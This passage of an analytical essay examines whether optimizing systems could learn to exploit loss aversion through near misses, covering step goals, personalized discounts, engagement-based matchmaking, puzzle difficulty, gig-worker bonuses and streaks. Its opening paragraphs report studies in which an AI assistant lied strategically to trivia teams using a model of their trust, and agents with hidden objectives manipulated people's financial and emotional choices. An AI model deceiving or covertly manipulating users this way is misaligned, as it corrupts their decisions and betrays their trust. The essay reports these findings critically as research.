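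Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, applied a similar method to teamwork. Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant and decided each round how much influence to give one another and the assistant. In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it tried to lower the team's score, using a model of the team's trust to choose when to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the team's most accurate player if that answer was wrong. Attacks based on a neural network and on a simpler psychological model both harmed the teams. Players also trusted the assistant less as it made more mistakes, so it had to weigh the damage from each lie against the influence it would lose. A system that relies on near misses would face the same trade-off.

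A system may not need a learned model of people to manipulate them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One was neutral, one had a hidden objective, and one had a hidden objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. Both agents with hidden objectives swayed people's decisions, and the one without the tactics could be just as effective. But the researchers built these agents to manipulate, so the trial doesn't show that a system would start manipulating people because of an ordinary commercial score.

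The most direct attempt to study learning systems that face loss-averse people is a simulation, *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026). A reward-maximizing learner played simple games against simulated people with loss aversion of λ = 2.25 and a reference point that shifted with experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly every pairing ended in mutual betrayal, so loss aversion gave the learner almost nothing to exploit. This isn't surprising, since each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does and wherever the reference point lies. The learner also couldn't set a target or change the payoffs. The study suggests that loss aversion makes people exploitable only if the system has a way to use it.

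A large US home-decor retailer emails each customer a daily discount of between 10% and 20%. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) fitted a model to 90 days of records from 360,000 customers and used it to choose each person's discount. In a test on 20 million customers, this raised revenue by 4.5% compared with the retailer's previous method. The model also learned the effect of a reference point. The researchers had included the largest discount of the past week among its 61 inputs, and the model learned from the records that customers who had recently received a large discount responded less to another one.

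The deployed system maximized only the next day's revenue. It often followed a good discount with a worse one because another good one would have had less effect, not to lower the customer's expectations. Baek and colleagues then considered a system with a longer view. If customers compare each offer with the best one from the past few days, the most profitable policy can be to send poor offers until they forget the last good one, then send a single good offer and start again. The retailer did not deploy this version. The records give the theory some support, since customers who received random discounts were generally less likely to buy after a good recent offer. However, fewer than one in 1,000 daily emails led to a purchase, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

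This is the clearest example of a deployed learning system responding to people's reference points, but it involves prices rather than effort. The profitable strategy also differs from a near-miss target, because the retailer gains when customers expect less, whereas a system that sets targets gains when people keep expecting to succeed.

### Conditions for discovery

A learning system can find a near-miss target on its own only if it has some control over the target or over people's progress. The Fitbit software had neither, so training could not have led it to one. Control can be indirect, as when a matchmaking system affects how often a player wins by choosing their opponents. The control must also be fine enough to produce a near miss. If the bandit in the worked example could set targets only in steps of 0.5, it would go from 3, which people meet, to 3.5, which makes them quit, and it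 would settle on 3.

The system also has to explore enough to come across near misses and measure their effect. How much exploration this takes depends heavily on how many things the system can vary. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) summarizes results on an employer that learns a pay scheme by trial, seeing only the outcome of each attempt. If the employer chooses only the worker's share of the proceeds, the average loss compared with the best fixed scheme falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, cutting that loss to a tenth takes about 1,000 rounds. If the employer can choose any payment for each of five possible outcomes, no algorithm can guarantee the same reduction in fewer than about 10 million rounds. Learning about a single target is much closer to the first case.

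A system can explore on a simulated person instead of live customers. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built did this, and a company with enough records could do the same. The records would need to include a variety of targets, preferably some that the company set at random. Energetic people tend to get hard targets, so without random targets the system may mistake the effect of their energy for the effect of the target.

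How far ahead the system has to plan depends on what it controls. A bandit scored on a single day's effort can find a near-miss target, as the worked example shows. Bringing people close to a fixed target and then holding them there takes planning over several days. With a longer horizon, the system also accounts for lost trust and people leaving, so near misses can become either more or less rewarding.

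Finally, the system needs data on how far each person is from the target, or at least on what they can usually do. Suppose half the people in the worked example have less stamina, so they stop at 2.4 when a target is out of reach and quit if it is above 2.8. The best single target is then 2.8, which the stronger half meet and the weaker half miss by 0.4, for an average score of 2.5. With individual histories, the system can set targets of 3.1 for the stronger half and 2.5 for the weaker half, so that everyone just misses and the average score is 2.7. It also needs up-to-date records to keep the targets slightly out of reach as people improve.

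| System | Control over target or progress | Exploration | Horizon | Data on distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalFit | Sets daily step goals | Follows its model's predictions | Future steps | Yes |
| Fitbit messages | None | Some random messages | 24 hours | No |
| Retailer's discounts | No target, but affects expectations | Separate group with random discounts | Next day | No, but records past discounts |
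| Investment-game adversary | No target, but sets repayments | On a simulated person | Ten rounds | No |

CalFit comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It chose the targets, used each person's steps and past goals, and planned for future activity. But it had no incentive to make people fail, because it lost nothing when someone met a goal and its model, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, treated success as a way to get more steps later. If a company pays for each success and its customers are slow to lose trust, much the same software could learn to make them fail.

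## Matchmaking and difficulty in video games

Game software can change how often people succeed without changing what counts as success. In a competitive game it chooses their opponents, and in a puzzle it can give them an easier or harder board. Game companies also record every result and how soon each person plays again, so they have most of what a system would need to discover near-miss targets. But the best-documented systems mostly keep people playing by letting them win at the right moment.

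### Pairing players to keep them playing

Online games usually pair people of similar skill, on the theory that players enjoy a close match. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed pairing people so that as few as possible stop playing. Most of them worked at Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher, and the title stands for engagement optimized matchmaking. In one popular EA game, they measured churn as the share of players who did not play again within seven days of a match. It varied a good deal with the player's last three results:

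| Last three results, oldest first | Churn |
|---|---|
| Draw–loss–win, loss–loss–win, loss–draw–win, or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw–loss–loss, loss–win–loss or loss–draw–loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win–win–loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

People who won after two losses were less likely to quit than people who had won three times in a row. Making people lose first would still increase quitting overall, because the losses raise the risk by more than the later win lowers it. If win–loss–loss is about as risky as draw–loss–loss, someone who keeps repeating two losses and a win has an average risk of quitting of about 4% per match, compared with 3.7% for someone who always wins. The table shows only correlations, and people who win three times in a row may differ in other ways from people who lose three times.

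To decide whether to pair players A and B, the system uses their skill ratings to estimate how likely each result is. It then uses each player's recent history to estimate how likely they are to quit after that result. The expected number of quitters from the match is

risk(A, B) = Σ P(r) × [c(A, r) + c(B, r)],

where r is a possible result (A wins, B wins or a draw), P(r) is its probability, and c is a player's chance of quitting after it. The system adds up these risks for everyone waiting and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total.

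Suppose player A has won twice in a row, player B has lost twice in a row, and draws are impossible. According to the table, the expected number of quitters per 100 such matches is 3.7 + 5.1 = 8.8 if A wins and 4.9 + 2.6 = 7.5 if B wins. If the two players are equally good, the expected number is 8.15. If B is good enough to win 80% of the time, the expected number falls to 7.76. The system therefore tends to give weaker opponents to people who have been losing and stronger ones to people who have been winning.

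Chen and colleagues show that matching by skill can be the best policy under the special assumption that churn depends only on the latest result and that two players who draw are less likely to quit than a winner and a loser. Their argument relies on evenly matched players drawing more often, but in their own data about 20% of matches were draws regardless of the skill gap.

The churn model used the goal difference in each of a player's last ten matches, so it could have learned that narrow defeats drive away fewer players than heavy ones. But the system predicted only whether the next match would be a win, a loss or a draw, so it had no way to aim for a narrow defeat.

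### A small gain in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches from the first half of 2016. They ran 10,000 rounds for each of five pool sizes and counted how many players would play again within eight hours.

| Players waiting | Kept by skill matching | Kept by engagement matching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
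| 300 | 156.05 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

The paper reports an average gain of 0.7%, but this excludes the smallest pool, which had 100 players. Including it lowers the average to 0.3%. The shortfall in that pool is odd because the same model chose the pairs and determined who quit, so engagement matching should have come out ahead at every pool size. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance played a larger role in the small pool, but the shortfall was significant in their own statistical test. If chance can produce a gap of 1.2% in this simulation, the smaller gains in the other pools are less certain than they look.

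The paper also says that engagement matching would retain 15% more players after 20 rounds. This figure comes from compounding a 0.7% gain per round (1.007^20). In the simulation, only about 52% of players continued after each match, and by the same arithmetic about two in a million would remain after 20 rounds. Keen players quit less often than that, but the calculation shows that the 15% figure means little without a simulation of the same people over many matches.

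### One loss from quitting

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) worked out what a matchmaking system should do if it plans ahead in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*. Their simplest model has two skill levels. Strong players always beat weak ones, equally skilled players each have an even chance of winning, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good. Under skill matching, a player who has just won gets through another 5 matches on average before quitting, and a player who has just lost gets through 3.

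If two strong players have just lost and two weak players have just won, skill matching pairs the strong players with each other, so one of them loses again and quits. The weak players also face each other, and both stay. If the system instead gives each strong player a weak opponent, both strong players win and both weak players suffer only their first loss, so all four stay.

The benefit continues after that round. Under skill matching throughout, the four players play 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16 more matches between them. If the system crosses the pairs once and then returns to skill matching, they play 4 matches in the first round and 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 16 afterwards, or 20 in total. Each strong player's expected stay doubles from 3 matches to 6, while each weak player's falls from 5 to 4.

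The optimal policy always makes as many of these pairings as it can. In the online appendix, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei calculate how much one more player of each kind would add to the total. When strong players are plentiful, an extra weak player who has just won adds 9 matches, compared with 5 under skill matching, because that player can serve as an easy opponent for someone about to quit. When there are far more weak players than strong ones, the policy also matches strong players who are one loss from quitting with weak players who are also one loss from quitting. The weak players lose and leave. The same number of players quit in that round as under skill matching, but more of those who remain are strong players, whom the system can easily keep by giving them weak opponents.

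The researchers assumed the rule about losing streaks but didn't specify how the optimizer should use it. The policy of rescuing strong players, and sometimes sacrificing weak ones, followed from the goal of keeping as many people playing as possible. Because the policy is a mathematical solution to a known model of behaviour, it is weaker evidence of discovery than a system that learns from real people. It also exploits a different distance than a near-miss target does, since it responds to how close players are to quitting and gives them a win.

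The researchers then fitted a more realistic model to records from Lichess, an online chess site, and estimated that the optimal policy would raise engagement by 4–6% compared with skill matching. The gain held up when they assumed that churn depends on how many recent matches a person has won instead of on losing streaks, with estimates between 4.3% and 6.6%. Across three other starting mixes of players, a policy that looked only one round ahead came within 0.3 percentage points of the optimal one, provided it broke ties in the right way.

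*Smarter Matchmaking* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the Lichess data covers 5.4 million matches and mentions gains of up to 50% under certain theoretical conditions. The gains are all calculations of what would have happened. Real players might notice the pattern and stop valuing wins the system arranged for them.

### Easier levels for people about to leave

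Puzzle games allow a more direct test, because the software can help one player without making another lose. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses an experiment that a company ran on about 330,000 players of a free mobile game similar to Candy Crush. Players match coloured pieces to complete each level within a limit on moves or time. Everyone in the experiment had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave.

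The company randomly chose 41.8% of these people to get easier boards. A written rule set how much help each person got each day, based on how much they had played in the previous week. For those who had played about 15 to 19 rounds, the chance that matching colours would appear together rose slightly. For those who had played five or fewer, that chance doubled, and useful special pieces became 45% more common. The goal of each level stayed the same.

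On the first day, people with easier boards won 51% of their rounds, compared with 37% for the others. They also played more rounds (6.8 versus 5.6) and passed about twice as many new levels. The next day, 32.2% of them came back, compared with 29.5% of the others. Over the next 30 days, they played on one more day and completed ten more rounds on average, an increase in engagement of about 20%.

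The company had expected easier boards to reduce spending, because the game sells extras that help people pass difficult levels. Its records seemed to support this. Players were more likely to spend money on harder levels, though they were also more likely to quit on them.

In the experiment, people with easier boards used extras less often, in 2.0% of rounds instead of 2.3%, but they played enough additional rounds to use more extras in total. They were also more willing to pay at "gates", which appear every 20 levels from level 40 and make people wait five days unless they pay about $1. Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the easier boards brought in an extra $0.07 or $0.08 per player over 30 days, about four-fifths of it from purchases. They based the estimate on typical advertising rates and purchase amounts because the company disguised its actual revenue.

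A system scored on extras used per round would have chosen the ordinary boards, while one scored on total spending over a month would have chosen the easier ones. The second would have let people succeed but could still have exploited their enthusiasm, since people who had made more progress paid more readily when a gate stopped them. Easier boards also increased purchases more among people further from the next gate, who could make more progress before reaching it.

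### When a near miss would pay

These results suggest a rule for when a profit-seeking system would turn a win into a near miss. Let V be what a player is likely to spend in the future if they stay. If the near miss raises immediate spending by g dollars on average and the chance of quitting by d, the change is profitable only if g is greater than d × V.

Suppose a player is worth $4 in future spending and failing a level makes them one percentage point more likely to quit. The near miss then loses the game an average of 4 cents per player. If the game sells a few extra moves for $1, at least four more players in 100 must buy them to make up for this. That would be a very large effect, since people with ordinary boards in the puzzle experiment spent real money in only about 0.13% of rounds.

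A near miss puts little future spending at risk when a player will leave soon anyway, or is so committed that they are unlikely to quit over it. A system that predicts each person's behavior well could therefore give easy boards to people who are wavering and near misses to committed players. The puzzle experiment can't rule this out, because it included only people who had been playing little and never gave anyone a harder board.

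Every competitive match that isn't a draw has a loser, so a matchmaking system can't prevent losses altogether. It may still be able to choose between a narrow defeat and a heavy one, and a system rewarded for keeping people playing could learn to favor narrow defeats if they drove fewer people away. Matching players by skill also produces many narrow defeats, so finding a lot of them would not show that a system was exploiting players.

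### Near misses in puzzle games

Candy Crush points out near misses to its players. Someone who runs out of moves far from the goal sees only a message saying so, while someone who nearly succeeded is also told how close they came, for example that they needed only two more jellies. The game also sells extra moves. The messages are good evidence that the game's designers chose to emphasize near misses, but they don't show that the boards produce more near misses than chance would.

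Larche, Musielak and Dixon (2016), in *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, asked 60 experienced players about each result as they played about eight games. A near miss was a loss in which the game's message showed that the player was no more than three moves from winning. Players found near misses more frustrating than any other result, but also reported the strongest urge to keep playing after them. Their hearts beat faster after near misses than after other losses.

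Near misses and the message always occurred together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. The researchers also did not control when near misses happened. They measured the urge to continue with a questionnaire, but everyone played a set number of games, so nobody could act on that urge. Stange and Dixon showed with scratch cards that a stronger urge doesn't necessarily lead people to buy more.

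In an experiment that controlled the margin of defeat, it made little difference to how much players wanted to continue. In *Near Miss in a Video Game*, Finserås, Krossbakken and colleagues (2019) asked 40 students to race four computer-controlled cyclists on four tracks. They rigged the game so that each student won once and lost once by each of two margins, about half a second and about ten seconds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average urge to continue was 3.9 after the narrow loss and 4.2 after the heavy one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two losses were also about equally frustrating.

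Both results could be right. The Candy Crush players had reached level 287 on average and cared about the game, while many of the students rarely played video games and had never seen the racing game. Forty people are also too few to detect a small effect. However, the racing game study randomized the order of the results, so it is a better test of whether coming close matters by itself.

What people say about a game can also be a poor guide to what they do next. In *All bang, little buck*, Ballou (2026) compared players' reports with records of their play, including 102,000 sessions of PowerWash Simulator. People who felt more competent, free and connected to others reported better experiences, but these feelings had little or no relationship with how much they played soon afterwards. The study didn't cover near misses, but it is another reason to want direct evidence before concluding that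 near misses keep people playing.

### What companies have put into use

Patents show that companies have considered using matchmaking to influence players, but not that any game does so. In 2017, the publisher Activision obtained a US patent on matchmaking that encourages purchases, for example by pairing a novice with an expert who uses an item the novice might want to buy. Activision said it had not used the system in any game. EA holds a patent on adjusting difficulty to keep people playing. When players dropped a lawsuit over this in 2021, EA said the technology had never been in its FIFA, Madden or NHL games. Neither company's statement rules out similar systems in other software.

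The EA matchmaking paper describes only a simulation, although it notes that the same method could maximize spending instead of retention. *Level Up* (2019) used records from a large game company to model how matching could increase play. Neither paper proves that the company involved adopted the method.

The Chinese company NetEase provides much stronger evidence. In *EnMatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a matchmaking system with reinforcement learning and tested it for two weeks in two live games, a three-a-side basketball game and a role-playing game with 15-a-side battles. The system chose the teams and was rewarded according to the predicted chance that each player would start another match within 30 minutes. Because it learned from predictions, it could train without experimenting on real players.

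With the same share of the games' traffic, the system produced between 13% and 17% more matches than two methods designed to make fair teams. Most of the gain came from scoring teams on engagement instead of fairness. When Wang and colleagues made this change to OptMatch, one of the older methods, it produced 11% more matches in the basketball game. They give no margins of error. Mixing skill levels may also have shortened waiting times, which could increase the number of matches even if players didn't enjoy them more.

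NetEase's churn figures again suggest that a system should avoid long losing streaks but gains little by letting people win every time. Among players in the main role on a team, 8.4% quit after three losses, compared with 4.9% after three wins and 4.0–5.1% after a mixture of the two. The trial shows that a company has used a learned policy, scored on engagement, to decide who plays whom. But Wang and colleagues report only how many matches people played. To show that the system had learned to produce near misses, they would also need to report the margins of defeat before and after training.

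## Pay targets in ride-hailing and delivery work

Ride-hailing companies use their apps to assign trips to drivers. If a company also pays a bonus for completing a certain number of trips, it controls both the target and how quickly a driver can approach it. Some drivers believe that companies use this control to keep them just short of the bonus. A company could do this and might sometimes profit from it, but the evidence that any company does is anecdotal.

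### How the bonuses work

A trip-count bonus pays a driver for finishing a given number of trips in a given period. *Optimizing Driver Incentives for Ride-Sourcing Services*, a George Washington University project page, gives the example of a driver who gets $10 after 20 orders and another $5 after 25. Uber calls its version Quest, and its offers vary between drivers and from week to week. In *The House Always Wins*, the law professor Veena Dubal describes Domingo, a Los Angeles driver who was offered $100 for 96 rides. In some other weeks he got no offer, even though his friends did.

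Domingo's $100 bonus averages about $1.04 a ride, but the whole amount depends on the last one. After 95 rides, the next was worth its fare plus $100. A driver doesn't have to be loss-averse to chase a bonus like this. One who values an hour at $20 should be willing to spend 45 minutes, or $15 worth of time, waiting for the last ride if the chance of getting it is better than 15%.

Many bonuses have further conditions. Gojek's *jun special incentive*, a daily bonus for drivers in Singapore, requires them to accept at least 60% of the orders they receive and complete at least 90% of those they accept. A driver who has accepted five orders out of ten would have to accept the next three in a row to reach 60%. Each order they decline takes them further from the bonus, and the app chooses which orders to send. pandariders' *Important Updates*, a page for foodpanda's couriers in Singapore, describes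 a similar requirement for daily and seven-day quests. Declining an order on the same day as a quest counts against the courier even outside the quest's hours.

Streak bonuses reward workers for an unbroken run, such as completing several trips in a row without declining one or reaching a delivery target several days in a row. Workers can lose the whole bonus with one miss, so the last day of a streak motivates them in much the same way as the last ride of a Quest.

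An app can also suggest a target without paying drivers to reach it. In 2017, the New York Times reported that when drivers tried to go offline, Uber could show them a message that they were $10 away from $330 in net earnings and ask whether they were sure they wanted to stop. If no reward depends on the figure, the message can work only by giving drivers a reference point or reminding them of one they already had.

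Software already decides who gets some kinds of bonus. Ong, Freund and Crapis (2021) describe a system at Lyft that offers drivers bonuses for moving to places where it expects demand. Lyft introduced it in all 320 of its cities in a little over a year, and it raised bookings by 0.5%. Its designers specified the optimization problem it solves, and it pays drivers for being in the right place rather than for completing a number of trips. It shows that a company can automate and personalize driver incentives on a large scale, but not that a system has learned to set trip targets out of reach.

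### Do drivers stop when they have earned enough?

A message about $330 should work best on drivers who already aim for a certain income each day. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler argued that many New York taxi drivers do. Standard economic theory predicts that drivers will work longer on busy days, when they earn more per hour, and shorter on slow ones. The researchers found the opposite in two of their three sets of records. Inexperienced drivers worked about 10% fewer hours on days when their hourly earnings were 10% higher, as they would if each stopped at a fixed sum.

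Errors in the records could produce some of this pattern. Hourly earnings are the day's takings divided by the hours worked, so a mistake in the hours also changes the hourly earnings. If a driver takes $200 in ten hours but the log shows eight, the day looks both shorter and better paid, at $25 an hour instead of $20. The researchers tried to correct for this, but in 2005 the economist Henry Farber took a different approach, examining whether drivers stopped or continued after each fare. He found that this depended mainly on how long they had been working and very little on how much they had earned. In 2015, using data on every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013, he found that drivers generally worked longer when pay was higher.

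Other economists continued to find signs of reference points. In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng argued that drivers have targets for both hours and income, based on what they expect from the day. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô later found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, but mostly if the extra money had come in recently, which suggests that their reference point adjusts to earlier earnings during the shift. Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2019), in *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Workers*, tried to reconcile the two sides. In their data, higher pay made people more likely to work and kept them working longer, but people also worked less once they reached an income goal.

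Experiments that raise pay at random avoid the problem with hourly earnings. *Labor Supply under Temporary Wage Increases* (2026) describes such an experiment with sellers of a Swedish street paper and reviews two earlier ones. In one, Swiss bicycle messengers worked more when their pay rose but put in less effort per hour, which the researchers attributed to reference points. In the other, researchers raised the earnings of some vendors in an Indian market by sending them buyers who bargained less skilfully. Those vendors worked longer hours, but only after a day's delay.

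Few drivers seem to work to a fixed daily sum, since they usually work more when pay is better. But a recent windfall can still make them stop sooner, and economists disagree about how large this effect is. Showing drivers an income figure in an app probably has some effect, though a weaker one than the 1997 results would suggest.

### Orders, hours and streaks in Thailand

A food-delivery platform in Thailand compared several kinds of bonus in 30 regions outside Bangkok in July and August 2025. The experiment, described in Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, used a switchback design, in which each region switches from one scheme to another over time. Giving different bonuses to riders in the same region would have distorted the results, because if a bonus led some riders to accept more orders, fewer would be left for the rest.

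Each month began with a week without regional bonuses. In each of the next two weeks, the platform gave each region one of four bonuses or none. It had sorted the regions into three groups of ten, based on whether it led its rivals, competed closely with them or trailed them, and it spread the five options evenly across the groups. It also adjusted the thresholds to riders' recent activity to keep them within reach of less active riders, not to produce near misses.

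A second draft, Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Workers*, reports the average change per rider compared with weeks without a bonus:

| Bonus | What the rider has to do | Hours online per day | Orders per day | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily hours | Work enough hours that day, including peak hours | +0.005 | +0.012 | +1.3 points |
| Daily orders | Complete enough orders that day | +0.002 | +0.012 | +3.2 points |
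| Streak hours | Meet the hours target on enough days that week | +0.002 | +0.015 | +3.5 points |
| Streak orders | Meet the order target every day in one part of the week | 0.000 | +0.031 | +6.2 points |

The largest increase in time online was 18 seconds a day, compared with an average working day of about five hours. None of the changes in hours or orders was statistically significant. The bonuses did significantly raise riders' acceptance rates under every scheme except the one based on daily hours.

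According to the first draft's abstract, paying for hours was generally more cost-efficient than paying for orders, but neither draft gives a cost per hour. The estimates in the table imply that extra hours were very expensive. Riders earned roughly 250 to 300 baht an hour. If a bonus added 0.005 hours per rider per day, an average payout of 1 baht per rider per day would cost 200 baht per extra hour, and the actual payouts were presumably much larger.

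But these estimates may be wrong. The p-value for the 18-second increase implies a margin of error of less than half a minute, which is implausibly precise for regions with about 170 riders each, whose daily hours typically vary by about three hours. In the draft's separate model of individual riders, those with a daily-hours bonus completed 3.8 fewer orders a day than those without a bonus, though the difference was about half as large on the first day. That model does not adjust for differences between regions or weeks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the experiment is weak evidence about how many extra hours of work the bonuses produce.

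The drafts also argue that a bonus's effect depends on the bonus before it. In regions where competition was close, an order streak raised acceptance by 22.5 points if it followed a daily-hours bonus, but lowered it by 0.7 points if it followed a daily-orders bonus. According to the schedule, each sequence occurred only once in that group, in Nakhon Si Thammarat in July and in Prachinburi in August. The 23-point gap could therefore reflect anything else that differed between those two regions in those two weeks. Across all 30 regions, the effects of sequence were no larger than chance would produce.

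In the finding most relevant to near misses, 58.8% of riders with a daily order target stopped within three orders of reaching it, and more than one in five stopped exactly on it, according to Sinchaisri's (2026) slides, *Designing & Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*. Some would have stopped around then anyway, because the platform based the targets on their usual activity. But riders with order streaks were much less likely to stop at the target.

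Sinchaisri suggests that a streak keeps riders going because their progress carries over to the next day. But once a rider has met the day's threshold, more orders that day add nothing to the streak. Working notes on the project from BOBALAB (2026) point to a simpler explanation, that the thresholds were too low. Riders may have passed them early, with most of the working day left.

### One ride short

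If drivers go home once they reach a target, a platform that needs them on the road has a reason to delay them from reaching it. Domingo believed that Uber was doing this to him. He had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, which he had budgeted for groceries. At 10 p.m., in a popular part of Los Angeles, he texted his partner that he would probably be home soon, then drove around for 45 minutes without getting another ride. He was sure that the app was giving rides to drivers further from their bonuses instead, to keep him available longer.

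Dubal calls the wait "an engineered outcome" but provides no dispatch records and no reply from Uber. The case comes from several years of ethnographic research with drivers who were organizing for better conditions, which Dubal describes more fully in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. Such research is a good way to learn what drivers experience and suspect, but it can't show whether the app would have treated Domingo differently if he had completed 60 rides, because he could see only his own offers.

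The policy researcher Vass Bednar gave a similar account to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Bednar had heard from workers that when they had an incentive to complete 40 drives in 24 hours, work seemed to get harder to find as they approached 40. The account is second-hand, and Bednar presented it as the workers' impression, not as an established fact.

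Whether a dispatch system would gain by holding drivers back depends on what it is scored on. A system scored on the number of available drivers could gain from keeping Domingo waiting, and one scored on profit could also save $100 if he gave up. If another driver is nearby, the customer hardly notices. But a system scored on completed trips might do better by sending him a trip at once, because a driver who needs one more will accept almost any trip. In Thailand, the order bonuses raised acceptance rates without measurably raising hours, which suggests that a platform could gain more from drivers' willingness to accept orders than from the extra time they spend available.

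A dispatch algorithm could also learn to keep drivers from reaching bonuses without a rule about bonuses, if its data reflected their weekly totals and it was rewarded for keeping them available. Neither Dubal nor Bednar has evidence about what data Uber's algorithm uses or what its designers reward it for.

### Other reasons for a long wait

Long waits can happen by chance. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2022), in *Driving the Drivers*, analysed ride-hailing records from a large Asian city. In an average hour, drivers completed 1.9 orders and spent about 19 minutes waiting, or about ten minutes per order. If orders arrive at random at this rate, about one wait in 90 lasts 45 minutes or more. Among 10,000 drivers who each needed one more ride, about 110 would wait at least that long. If orders came half as often, more than 1,000 would. Los Angeles may be quite different, but many drivers on any large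 platform will have waits like Domingo's even if its dispatcher ignores bonuses.

Drivers also tend to reach the end of a target late in a shift, when fewer people want rides. This matters a lot for a target of 40 drives in 24 hours, which would take about 21 hours at 1.9 orders an hour and more than 13 even at three an hour. Anyone who gets close to such a target has probably worked through several quiet periods, and may well find work scarcer towards the end. If many drivers have bonuses with the same deadline, they will also compete for their last few rides at the same time, which makes them all wait longer.

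Memory probably exaggerates the pattern. A driver may forget a 45-minute wait after the 40th ride, but the same wait after the 95th puts $100 at risk. Drivers whose last ride arrives in four minutes have little reason to mention it. And drivers who end the night one ride short had, almost by definition, a long wait at that point.

The app may also favour some drivers for reasons unrelated to bonuses. Chen, Luo and Yuan found good evidence of this in records of 40,104 drivers from December 2018. They classed drivers as high-performing if they regularly worked at least two consecutive hours at midday or at night, when the company wanted more drivers. In a typical hour, these drivers got 7.1% more orders, waited 10.5% less and earned 8.2% more than the others. The pay gap was almost the same among drivers working in the same hour and square kilometre, so choosing better locations does not explain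 it. Drivers and software engineers also told the researchers that the company gives priority to people who work long hours and during driver shortages.

Some of the gap could still arise because drivers who happen to get more orders have more reason to keep working. But Chen, Luo and Yuan give an example of why a company would want to reward long hours through dispatch. Four passengers need rides in the morning and two in the afternoon, and each ride earns the driver $1 and the company $1. Two drivers, Jack and Rose, can work in the morning, but only Jack might work in the afternoon, when he could instead do something worth $3 to him. If the company divides the morning rides equally, Jack makes $2 and takes the afternoon off, for a total value of $5, because working all day would bring him only $4.

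The company can change Jack's mind by giving him three morning rides if he works all day and one if he doesn't. Working all day is now worth $5 to him and leaving early is worth $4, so he works the extra half-day. All six passengers get a ride, and the company makes $6 instead of $4. Jack is no better off than he was with equal treatment, and Rose has lost a ride. In a fuller model fitted to the data, Chen, Luo and Yuan estimate that ending this preferential treatment would initially cut the company's revenue by about 12%.

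This research makes Domingo's suspicion more plausible because it indicates that a large platform used waiting time to influence how drivers work. But the rule it describes would have helped him, since drivers in that city who worked a lot waited less, and he had completed 95 rides in a week. For the rule to explain his 45-minute wait, Uber's version would have to work differently, or other drivers nearby would have to rank even higher.

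### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports the direct test, which would be whether drivers one ride short of a bonus wait longer than drivers well short of one at the same place and time. Dubal and Bednar rely on what drivers said, while Chen, Luo and Yuan compare work schedules and have no data on how close anyone was to a bonus. BOBALAB's notes on the Thai experiment list the "gap to threshold" as a variable to construct, but give no waiting times for different gaps.

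A platform that keeps its dispatch and bonus records could make this comparison, and may already have done so privately. Outsiders would need access to those records. Drivers in Europe and the United States have sued under data-privacy laws to find out how the apps set their pay, and Dubal notes that others have begun pooling their own data. Records from drivers' phones would be enough to measure waiting times near a bonus if they also included drivers who got their last ride without trouble.

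## Feeds, streak reminders and chatbots

A delivery bonus requires a rider to complete a set number of orders. A social media feed usually has no such target, because nobody earns anything for scrolling past a certain number of posts. People can still feel that they have fallen short if they compare the result with some other reference point. It may be what they expected to see, so that an ordinary video disappoints them after several very funny ones. It may be their usual like count, if a photo gets 40 likes instead of 50. Or it may be an unbroken run of daily use, which is the closest thing to an explicit target in many of these products.

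The software behind a feed can influence these comparisons, for instance by deciding how many people see a photo, which affects whether it gets 50 likes. If disappointed people came back more often to check, the software could in principle learn to keep their photos just short of their usual number of likes. Most research on feeds is about broader questions, such as whether longer sessions leave people better off and whether a recommender can gain by changing its users' opinions. Streaks allow a closer look at the psychology of targets.

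### A target that is always one day away

*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) defines a streak as doing the same thing three or more times in a row. The language-learning app Duolingo and the meditation app Headspace both count consecutive days of practice, and a missed day normally resets the count to zero.

The value function from prospect theory suggests why this could be so effective. Suppose someone with a 100-day streak treats 100 days as their reference point, with α = ½ and λ = 2. Missing today's lesson would feel like a loss of 2√100 = 20, which a single lesson prevents. If they miss the day, the next lesson would take the count from 0 to 1 and reduce the felt loss only from 20 to 19.9. The lesson that saves the streak would therefore be worth about 200 times as much to them as the one that starts a new streak. A long streak puts the user one lesson away from a large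 loss every day, whereas a step goal motivates them most in the last few hundred steps of a day.

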